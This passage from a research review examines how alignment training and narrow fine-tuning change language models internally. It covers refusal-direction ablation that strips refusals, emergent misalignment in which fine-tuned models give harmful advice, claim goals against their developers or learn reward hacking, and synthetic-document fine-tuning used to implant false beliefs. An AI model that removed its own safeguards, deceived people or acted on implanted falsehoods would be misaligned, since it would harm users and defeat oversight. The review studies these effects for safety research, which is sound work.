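Other studies have found that language models lean left. Tam points out that these studies usually force the model to agree or disagree, which rules out a balanced answer, and suggests that this format may explain their results.

To look for political content directly, Tam read the tweets that most strongly activated the most partisan features and identified five features with a recognisable theme, such as attacks on Joe Biden. In the base model, these features were active on a few prompts. One, which Tam associated with social justice, was also active on prompts about breakfast and buying a car. In the Instruct model, all five were zero on every prompt. But this SAE keeps only the 64 strongest of its 32,768 features, so a zero means only that a feature was not among those 64.

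To test for causal effects, Tam added the vectors of individual features to the layer 18 activations while the models wrote. At the highest strength, the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still described what the programmes were designed to do. The progressive advocacy feature changed the base model's text on abortion, but the Instruct model's tone stayed balanced. Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan directions in place but stops them from affecting the text.

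The experiment does show that these vectors have much less effect on the Instruct model's text, at least on the 12 prompts Tam used. Tam also reports that steering moved the partisan score equally in both models, as evidence that the Instruct model's activations still respond. But this result follows from the arithmetic. For a feature vector d added with strength α,

$$(h+\alpha d)\cdot w-h\cdot w=\alpha\,d\cdot w$$

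The right-hand side doesn't contain h, so the shift would be the same in any two networks with activations of the same size.

"Severs" is also too strong a word. In the earlier work, steering the Instruct model along the whole direction w reversed its stance on some subjects and made it invent political authorities, so the connection still works under suitable steering. At the same strength, steering along w moves the score about eight times as far as steering along the anti-Biden feature, so the individual features may have been too weak to affect the Instruct model.

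The study also doesn't establish that the partisan structure survived from the base model. Tam fitted the direction only on the Instruct model and acknowledges that the base model's scores can't be interpreted as partisan without a probe fitted to that model. Fitting one and applying each probe to both models would show whether the two models represent partisanship in the same way.

### Knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence

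Du and colleagues made this kind of comparison for several other properties, using the same Llama model among others. They tested the base version, the Instruct version, and one with supervised fine-tuning only. That last version comes from a separate project, Tülu 3, and isn't an earlier stage of Meta's Instruct model, so differences between it and Instruct can't be attributed to preference training alone.

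For factual knowledge, the researchers compared patching maps, which show which tokens and layers carry the information behind a true-or-false verdict. The base and Instruct models' maps correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 on seven sets of statements. These figures somewhat overstate the similarity, because the researchers first set all values in the lower half of each map's range to zero. Patching activations from one model into another is more informative. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the fine-tuned versions, but activations from the fine-tuned versions often failed in the base model. The fine-tuned models can therefore still use the old form of the information, and have also developed new forms that the base model cannot use.

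The truth direction changed little between the base model and the Instruct model. On statements about cities, a probe fitted on the base model classified the Instruct model's activations with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's own probe. The two probes' accuracies were within four points of each other on all six sets of statements, and neither probe was fitted on statements from the set it was tested on. Adding the base model's truth direction also flipped the Instruct model's verdicts about as well as adding the Instruct model's own direction.

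The same probe reached only 81.1% on the base model's activations for cities. Training apparently left the direction unchanged but made true and false statements about cities easier to separate along it.

Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in the same way as the truth direction, using harmful and harmless requests. They then removed it from a model's activations on harmful requests, or added it on harmless ones. The table shows how often the Instruct version of Llama refused.

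| Direction taken from | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |
| SFT version | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |

Before any fine-tuning, the base model already refused 21% of harmful requests, and adding its own refusal direction made it refuse 59% of harmless ones. The same direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model, which is good evidence that training changed how the model refuses as well as how often. The Instruct model's direction does cause refusals in the base model, so the base model's later layers can respond to a direction that it does not normally use for refusing.

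The SFT version falls in between. Adding the base model's direction raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%, but removing that direction left its refusals of harmful requests at 99%. Its later layers still respond to the old direction, but refusal no longer depends on that direction. Since this version already refused nearly every harmful request, supervised fine-tuning can produce most of the change in behaviour without preference training.

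Du and colleagues also looked for the source of changes in confidence. They examined entropy neurons, which make the distribution over next tokens sharper or flatter without changing the tokens' ranking. The base and fine-tuned models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so the researchers conclude that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. But they did not measure the neurons' activity, which can change after training even when the weights don't. Nobody has yet shown which mechanism makes these models more confident.

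### Six algorithms on three models

Researchers can isolate the effects of preference training by starting from a model that already follows instructions. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) did this with three models of 3 to 4 billion weights. They trained each model with six algorithms, using low-rank adapters and versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers ranked by quality.

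Their probe tested how clearly the activations distinguish preferred from rejected answers. For each pair, they took the activation at the last token of each answer and subtracted one from the other. The probe then predicted whether the preferred or the rejected answer came first in the subtraction, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives its accuracy at the best layer.

| Algorithm | What it learns from | Llama 3.2 | Qwen3 | SmolLM3 |
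|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| PPO | Rewards for the model's own answers, as in standard RLHF | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| SimPO | Answer pairs, without a reference model | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| DPO | Answer pairs, with a reference model | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| ORPO | Answer pairs, with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| GRPO | Rewards compared within a group of answers | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
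| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% |

Sinha and colleagues attribute these differences to the algorithms' objectives. For example, they argue that KTO penalises bad answers more strongly and so separates them better from good ones. They conclude that KTO and GRPO make preferences easier to read, that DPO and ORPO make them harder to read in Llama and Qwen, and that PPO and SimPO largely preserve the existing geometry.

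But the runs differed in learning rate as well as objective. ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, KTO and SimPO, which makes each update larger. After ORPO, Llama's score on a conversation test fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10, so its lower probe accuracy may reflect general damage to the model.

The large gain in probe accuracy after KTO also needs checking, because the algorithms used different versions of UltraFeedback and each probe seems to have used its own algorithm's version. If the answers in some versions are easier to tell apart, accuracy could rise without any change in the model. KTO and SimPO both used the same learning rate and one pass through their data, yet probe accuracy on Llama rose by 11.4 points after KTO and 0.2 after SimPO. Testing every model on the same pairs would show how much of this gap comes from the algorithm.

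Sinha and colleagues trained crosscoders to explain the probe results. They report that DPO rotated shared features and that ORPO weakened them. But in 17 of their 18 comparisons, they counted a feature as exclusive to the trained model if that model accounted for more than half of the feature's total vector length. A perfectly shared feature is split evenly, so a tiny difference could make a shared feature look new. About 95% of the features in each dictionary were also inactive by the end of training. The crosscoders are therefore weak evidence of what happened to individual features, and the researchers did not test their explanations with interventions.

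### Preferences that pretrained models can already separate

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, compared pretrained models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families with versions that had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Linear probes could already distinguish preferred from rejected answers in the pretrained models. Their accuracy was mostly similar after training, slightly higher for some families and slightly lower for others.

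The choice of dataset mattered more. Accuracy peaked above 75% on Nectar but levelled off around 60% on HH-RLHF, where human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. The pretrained models had not simply memorised the labels, since Llama 2 reached 78.3% on Nectar despite coming out four months before it.

Galatolo and Beloucif also report that training moved the average activations of preferred and rejected answers further apart, by up to 40%. Probe accuracy can stay similar despite this, because if the spread within each group grows by the same proportion, a probe makes as many mistakes as before.

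The result was different for PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. The averages were clearly separate in the pretrained model but moved closer together or nearly coincided after training. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that alignment erases preferences that differ from those the developers trained on, but the distance between averages can't establish this. Showing erasure would require a probe to succeed on the pretrained model and a new probe, fitted to the trained model, to fail.

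### Stage by stage in OLMo 2

OLMo 2 is an open model family with public checkpoints after each stage of training, so researchers can separate the effects of SFT and DPO. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version on a memory task. The prompt lists several names with their assigned tasks, followed by some distracting text and a question about which task belongs to one of the names. They used a probe to test whether the correct task could be read from the model's activations.

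Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the probe's accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953 and reduced the model's errors from 194 to 58 in 400 trials. DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage hardly changed the probe's accuracy, and errors fell only to 49 and then 48. Most of the change therefore came from SFT, as it did for expressed values in *Value Drifts*. But the probe's accuracy was already so high after SFT that the probe could hardly have detected a further improvement.

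Ravulapalli and Chadha also followed an OLMo 3 model through reinforcement learning on programming problems. The accuracy of a probe fitted on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When they fitted a new probe at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, so at least part of the information seems to have remained readable in a different form. On memory-task prompts with ten pairs, the model's own accuracy also fell, from 59% to 51%.

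### Do the results conflict?

Most of these results are compatible, because the studies started from different models and probed for different things.

| Study | Comparison | What the probe reads | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Base and Instruct | Whether a statement is true | −4 to +14 points |
| Sinha and colleagues | Instruction-tuned model before and after further preference training | Which of two answers is better | −6 to +16 points |
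| Galatolo and Beloucif | Pretrained and preference-trained | Whether an answer is a preferred one | Mostly small |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | Base, SFT, DPO and final model | A task stated in the prompt | +17 points at SFT, then almost flat |

The OLMo probe targets a task assigned in the prompt, so its result doesn't show whether DPO makes preferences easier to read and can't contradict the drop of about four points that Sinha and colleagues found after DPO in two of their models. Galatolo and Beloucif's study is the closest match to theirs, with some of the same model families and UltraFeedback among its datasets. But its baseline is a pretrained model, whereas Sinha and colleagues' baseline is an assistant already trained on preferences or instructions. Preferences might be equally easy to read in both baselines, and a further round of DPO might then lower accuracy a little.

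The large gains after KTO and GRPO are harder to reconcile with the mostly small changes Galatolo and Beloucif reported. The gains might be specific to those algorithms or come from the data used for the probes. The comparison of the six algorithms doesn't yet show which explanation is right.

### Recognising good answers and preferring them

A model whose activations separate good answers from bad ones prefers the good ones only if this information makes it more likely to write them. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, higher probe accuracy did not come with better answers. KTO gave Llama its highest probe accuracy but barely changed its conversation score, which was 6.33 before training and 6.31 after. SimPO gave Llama its best conversation score, 6.62, while probe accuracy hardly changed. The test had only 80 turns per model, so small differences may be due to chance, but it provides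 no evidence that KTO's much better separation produced better answers.

Galatolo and Beloucif found a similar gap when they asked models to judge pairs of answers. The smallest Qwen 3, with 0.6 billion weights, picked the preferred answer about half the time on all three standard datasets, which is no better than guessing. A probe trained on 500 examples of the same model's activations reached 57.7% on HH-RLHF, 62.1% on UltraFeedback and 75.3% on Nectar. Optimising the judging prompt did not help this model. Its activations therefore contained usable information about quality that its judgments did not reflect. Larger models judged much better on two of the datasets. The 14-billion-weight Qwen 3 reached 89.9% on Nectar but still did no better than chance on HH-RLHF.

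A model asked to judge two answers could also fail to pick the better one, yet still give it a higher probability when writing. DPO trains the probabilities of the answers themselves, so a test of its effect on preferences should compare those probabilities as well as the model's judgments.

Even when a model gives the wrong answer, its output probabilities may contain information about the right one. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a model that must choose between A and B. The score for A is always 0, while the score for B is −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. The model therefore always ranks A first, with a probability of 88% when A is correct and 73% when B is correct. A probe could read the correct answer from the activations without error, but anyone who knew this rule could also read it from B's probability. The information changes the output probabilities, but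 not enough to overcome the model's strong prior for A.

One test compared how well the correct answer could be predicted from the final activations of Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion weights, and from its scores for the possible answers. On the questions that the fully pretrained model got wrong, the test detected no advantage for the activations, but with only 193 such questions, it could have missed a modest one.

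## How can training on a narrow task change behaviour everywhere?

Training on a narrow task can change a model's answers on every subject if it strengthens something the model uses for every subject, such as a representation of the kind of character it is writing as. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, where a model trained to give one kind of bad answer also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers have found activation directions that control this effect, and at least some of these directions existed before the narrow training. But the resulting models often contradict themselves, including about their own identity.

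### Insecure code and harmful advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security vulnerabilities. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the study, the trained model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of cases. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained about their husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman.

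The share of harmful answers depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers. The newer GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers 50% of the time after training, according to another news report, Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*.

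These rates come from a second language model that scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that such a rate depends on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and can include answers that reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment. They instead scored eight behaviours separately, including deception and discrimination, on prompts from outside the training subject. Models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways.

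Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither caused the effect. The code for the security course was nearly the same as in the main experiment, so the harm seems to come from what the examples imply about whoever is answering. But Nadaf did not find this contrast in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, which gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

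### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle-layer activations for text from its pretraining data. Then they fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and used 44 unrelated questions to compare how active the autoencoder's features were before and after fine-tuning.

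The researchers took the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most, out of the SAE's 2.1 million, and steered the model with each one. Ten had a particularly strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, activates on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role.

Adding this feature's vector to the original GPT-4o's activations made it give misaligned answers, while subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them behave better. The researchers limited the strength of this steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. The feature also became more active without steering in every misaligned model, and this increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. This evidence doesn't depend on steering, which might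 only have activated a dormant pathway, as in the patching illusion.

The feature existed before the narrow fine-tuning, since the SAE had learned it from pretraining text and the feature could already steer the original model. But the researchers kept the SAE fixed, so it would have missed any new feature that fine-tuning created.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas in pretraining because it has to predict what different people and fictional characters write. Strengthening a malicious persona makes bad car advice more likely and so lowers the training loss. The same persona also affects answers about money, politics and marriage. This would explain why reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer, produced emergent misalignment too. After such training, some reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

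*Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours another possible explanation, that narrow training erodes the model's existing safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

Several features seem to be involved, and they have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar mixture in other models, where features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became stronger and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became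 weaker. But most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection with alignment.

The toxic persona could also become more active without visibly changing the answers. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, its activity rose substantially, but the misalignment score stayed at zero. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

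The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Thirty-five training steps of four examples each reduced the insecure-code model's misaligned answers to 0.1% when the examples were secure code, and to 0.5% when they were correct health advice. After longer training, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had apparently suppressed the general misalignment without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

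*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that models recovered almost at once, but traced this largely to a trivial cause, differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The study found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment.

### One direction or several?

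If all these models become misaligned in the same way, a direction found in one should have the same effect in the others. To test this in 2025, Soligo and colleagues took a misaligned model and subtracted its average activation on aligned answers from its average activation on misaligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues, adding the resulting vector to the original model made it misaligned, and removing this direction from several differently trained models made them more aligned.

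The direction was found in a fine-tuned model, so finding it doesn't show that it existed before fine-tuning. The steering result shows that the original model's later layers could already respond to it. The removal result is better evidence of a shared mechanism, because removing the direction also had an effect in models that weren't used to find it.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) used the same method on other training data and found that the cosine similarities between directions were close to zero, compared with above 0.8 for Soligo and colleagues' models. Steering with the later study's directions still produced misaligned answers. Whether models share a direction therefore seems to depend on the training data, and emergent misalignment may have several internal causes.

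*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads in each fine-tuned model by how much they contributed to that model's own misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in every model, and activations from these heads in one model could partly replace those in another. Several models can therefore share part of the mechanism.

### What existed before the fine-tuning

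Chen and colleagues (2025) extract persona vectors from a model that has had no narrow fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers use one prompt to elicit a trait, such as evil, and another to elicit its opposite. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or fail to show the intended trait. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of remaining answers. Adding it to the model's activations during writing strengthens the trait. Researchers also use such vectors to monitor fine-tuning and to filter out training data that would strengthen an unwanted trait.

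Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors at 17 checkpoints in the pretraining of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. They could extract vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and early ones still worked on the finished assistant. Yet the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining. That is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but low enough that the direction could have changed considerably during pretraining. A direction with a similar effect therefore survives, but this is weaker evidence of stability than an unchanged representation would be.

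These experiments show that a base model can contain a direction for evil, but not that narrow fine-tuning uses it. Nadaf tested this in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Nadaf gave the model each answer twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was the same, the difference in activations had to come from the description. Nadaf did this for four subjects, including code and sport, and the resulting directions overlapped far more than chance would predict. The shared part formed a small subspace, meaning the set of all combinations of a few directions.

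Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. This cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left them at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, which had no harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, but adding a random vector of the same length produced none.

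As a serious side effect, the removal also stopped the model from learning the harmful behaviour it was being trained on. The model may need the subspace to portray any bad character, in which case removing it would prevent both the narrow behaviour and its spread. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers. The experiment covers a single model. Because that model was already an assistant, the experiment doesn't show whether the subspace dates from pretraining.

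*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that the starting model matters. The researchers used a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This worked with activations from both the pretrained model and the assistant. Which questions get misaligned answers therefore depends partly on structure that existed before the harmful training.

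### The training topic in unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning also leaves a simpler trace, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They took 10,000 random pieces of web text and compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in the middle layer:

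$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_{F,i,j}-h_{B,i,j}\big)$$

N is the number of texts, j the token position, and F and B the fine-tuned and original models. The average difference often revealed the training topic, even though the texts were unrelated to it. To interpret the difference, the researchers inserted it into a token-repetition prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted instead. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations also made the model write text resembling its training data, even when the user asked for a joke about a barista.

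To check that they weren't reading too much into such lists, the researchers gave the activation results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. After sending five prompts to the models, GPT-5 identified the general topic or purpose of the training for 91% of them. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The average difference is the same vector for every text, so it can't carry information about any particular one. It looks like an internal counterpart of a stronger prior, pushing the model towards talking about cakes or shares before anything in the input makes those topics relevant.

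The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its loss by always encoding "baking", without having to detect when the subject is relevant. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the average difference with the original model's value:

$$\tilde h_F=h_F+\frac{(h_B-h_F)\cdot\bar\delta}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}\,\bar\delta$$

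Replacing activations along the trace's direction made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, but made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text. In those two, the trace had improved predictions on the training topic and harmed them elsewhere, as expected from overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse at predicting web text, but replacing activations along other directions did about as much damage.

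Mixing ordinary pretraining texts into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Adding one for every ten fine-tuning texts reduced it considerably, and with equal numbers of both, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the topic. But in a small Llama model, the mixture also weakened what the training was supposed to teach, and it did so to a lesser degree in the other models. A missing trace can therefore mean that the model learned this without overfitting, or that it barely learned it.

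Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces chat assistants left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for ordinary assistants. Most studies of emergent misalignment use such narrowly trained models.

### Twenty answers to the same question

If narrow fine-tuning gave a model a new persona, the model should describe that persona in much the same way each time. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* by asking models the same questions repeatedly. Answers can also vary because a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference, so they wrote 175 short questions that have a single clear reading and either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. Examples include whether it's fine to drive home after four beers and whether the model has goals its developers didn't intend.

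Each model answered every question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 read all 20 answers together and sorted them into groups, putting two answers in different groups only if nobody could sincerely hold both. The score is the entropy of the groups:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Here p_k is the share of answers in group k. Twenty compatible answers score 0, even if their wording varies. One incompatible answer out of 20 gives 0.20 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), an even split between two positions gives 0.69, and five equally common positions give 1.61. A model that always refuses, or always says the question is unclear, also scores 0.

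Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.06 nats and took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. The narrowly fine-tuned models, all versions of GPT-4.1, had average scores 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher. GPT-4.1 is itself a fine-tuned assistant, so the contradictions come from the narrow training, not from fine-tuning in general.

The model trained on insecure code averaged 0.89 nats, equivalent to between two and three equally common positions on every question. It gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times to describe itself, whereas GPT-4.1 gave one. When asked how it differed from a standard assistant, it said once that it could generate malware and another time that it specialised in romance. Asked about unintended goals, it claimed in one answer that it wanted to discredit its developers and in another that it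 wanted to make the world a better place.

The researchers also examined a model from earlier work, which had learned individually harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. The earlier study reported that the model had adopted a Hitler persona, because it gave his details when asked its own name and parents. Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked "Who am I?" A model with a coherent Hitler persona would distinguish itself from the user. This model seems instead to have a strong prior for mentioning Hitler whenever a question concerns identity. The original five questions couldn't distinguish such a prior from a persona.

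The main alternative explanation is that narrow training simply damaged the models. Two of them, the one trained on insecure code and one trained on examples of reward hacking, did get worse at school mathematics, and these two also contradicted themselves most. Adding more detailed reasoning to the training answers reduced the contradictions but did not eliminate them.

| Model | GSM8K score | GSM8K score with added reasoning | Fall in entropy with added reasoning |
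|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, original | 94% | – | – |
| Insecure code | 78% | 93% | 0.27 nats |
| Reward hacks | 74% | 85% | 0.33 nats |
| Hitler biography | 95% | 95% | 0.16 nats |

With added reasoning, the insecure-code model regained almost all its mathematical ability, but its entropy was still about 0.62 nats, roughly ten times the frontier average. The Hitler model contradicted itself without losing any ability. Damage to the models' abilities may well explain some of the contradictions in the two weakened models, and in the reward-hacking model even with added reasoning, but it can't explain all of them.

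Two other remedies were tested only on models trained to give economic answers with a left-wing or right-wing slant. Rewriting the answers in the tone of an assistant made no discernible difference on the main questions, though it seemed to help on a smaller set of factual ones. Mixing in an equal number of harmless examples reduced the contradictions to the level of the original GPT-4.1. This result fits the overfitting explanation of activation traces, but nobody has shown that mixing would work for insecure code. One version of the Hitler model was trained mostly on ordinary data, with Hitler answers only when a trigger phrase was present. That model still confused itself with the user when the trigger was present.

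On the smaller set, the researchers asked each of 20 questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. Most of the variation came from repeating the same prompt, and changing the framing added comparatively little. By contrast, Mistral-7B's portrait ratings never changed on repetition but shifted with small changes to the prompt.

The grouping looks reliable, since shuffling the answers or using a smaller judge model gave very similar groups. Choosing the questions was more subjective, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge that what they consider clear-cut largely matches what developers train assistants to say. A low score doesn't prove that a model is coherent in other respects.

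Graham and colleagues found that, in each of three model families, the largest model's answers to the same question disagreed less often than the smallest model's. This appears to conflict with earlier work by Hägele and colleagues, which found that models become less coherent as they grow, but that work measured incoherence as the share of a model's errors that came from random variation. On that measure, a model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine gets the worst possible score of 1, because its only error is random, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

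### A real shift without a stable identity

A model can shift internally toward a malicious persona and still lack a stable identity. The steering experiments show that persona directions affect a model's answers, but the effect varies widely. In Nadaf's misaligned Qwen model, the share of harmful answers ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others.

Sampling could explain why a model's answers to the same question contradict each other. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a malicious opening sentence from almost zero to 20%. After such an opening, the rest of the answer will tend to match it, and in the other 80% of cases the model answers as it did before fine-tuning. Each answer may be coherent by itself, but the choice between the two kinds of opening has an entropy of 0.50 nats. Graham and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the noble excuses some models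 gave for bad behaviour. They suggest that the old prior towards harmless answers is still active and mixes with the new tendency, but they did not examine any activations.

The direction for a persona can therefore meet most of the requirements for a stable representation even when the persona itself does not. The same vector may be present in every conversation and have the same effect whenever it is active, but the model's output may describe it as malicious in one conversation and as helpful or a writer of romances in another.

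The two lines of evidence come mostly from different models, and Wang and colleagues averaged the activity of the toxic persona feature over many answers. Measuring the feature separately in each of 20 answers to "Who are you?" would connect the two lines of evidence. If the feature were active only in the malicious answers, the model would be switching between personas. If it were equally active in all 20, fine-tuning would have shifted the model by a constant amount, and sampling would determine which identity the user sees.

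## Can fine-tuning make a model believe a new fact?

Fine-tuning can make a model treat a plausible false statement much as it treats facts from pretraining. The model uses the statement in related tasks, defends it against objections, and has activations that resemble those for true statements. It abandons statements that contradict basic science more readily. Training a model to play a character with false beliefs has a much smaller effect on the activations associated with truth.

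Training a model on a false fact directly tests how deeply fine-tuning changes it, because researchers know exactly what they added and can check that the original model rejected it. "Belief" here means meeting the standards of coherence, uniformity and use set out earlier.

### Forty thousand documents about one false fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on invented documents that all treat the same false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to teach models, for example, that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The procedure has four steps:

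1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including supporting details and consequences.
2. A language model suggests types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then specific ideas for each type, and writes the documents.
3. The language model criticises and revises them.
4. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and use a low-rank adapter to train a chat model to predict the text, as in pretraining.

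The invented documents contained about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 per fact to generate. Most experiments used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and added one fact at a time. The 24 false facts fell into four groups.

| Group | Example | Conflict with what the model knew |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
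| Before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of one event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights so that the model's activation for a subject, such as the right temperature for cakes, leads to a new answer. AlphaEdit needs short statements, so they split each invented world into many single-sentence facts.

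### Using the fact and defending it

The first tests checked whether the models applied the fact when not asked about it directly. The models had to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and ambiguous answers did not count. Both prompting and SDF led models to use the false facts widely, while AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of a fact without changing its consequences.

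Slocum and colleagues challenged prompted and SDF models in two tests. In one, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In the other, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, while SDF models mostly kept it, and some tried to convince their opponent by citing details from the invented documents. In Qwen 3 with 32 billion weights, longer reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken six implanted facts.

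Fine-tuning implanted the egregious facts less robustly than the others. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. Egregious facts also needed more varied training material. For one of them, replacing the 40,000 documents with repeated passes over 2,000 lowered the rate of false answers to open questions from 80% to 50%, with the same amount of computation. Across all 24 facts, fine-tuning generally worked better when the original model gave the false answer a higher probability, and this probability explained about 60% of the variation in most of the tests.

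The results for events after the end of the training data are also weaker evidence, because the original model already tended to favour the false versions. The true events were often surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and in the false versions they had not happened. The subtle facts and the earlier events provide stronger evidence, because fine-tuning had to override something the model had already learned.

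SDF can also strengthen a prior for mentioning the fact. Models trained without the web pages brought it up when answering distantly related questions. When Slocum and colleagues told a model that it had recently learned something false and asked what it was, the model sometimes named the implanted fact. But it named the fact about as often when they told it that the information was true. The model apparently mentioned the fact readily without treating it as false. Adding the web pages and starting every document with a fixed marker, excluded from the training loss, greatly reduced these mentions without weakening belief much.

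### Truth probes on the implanted facts

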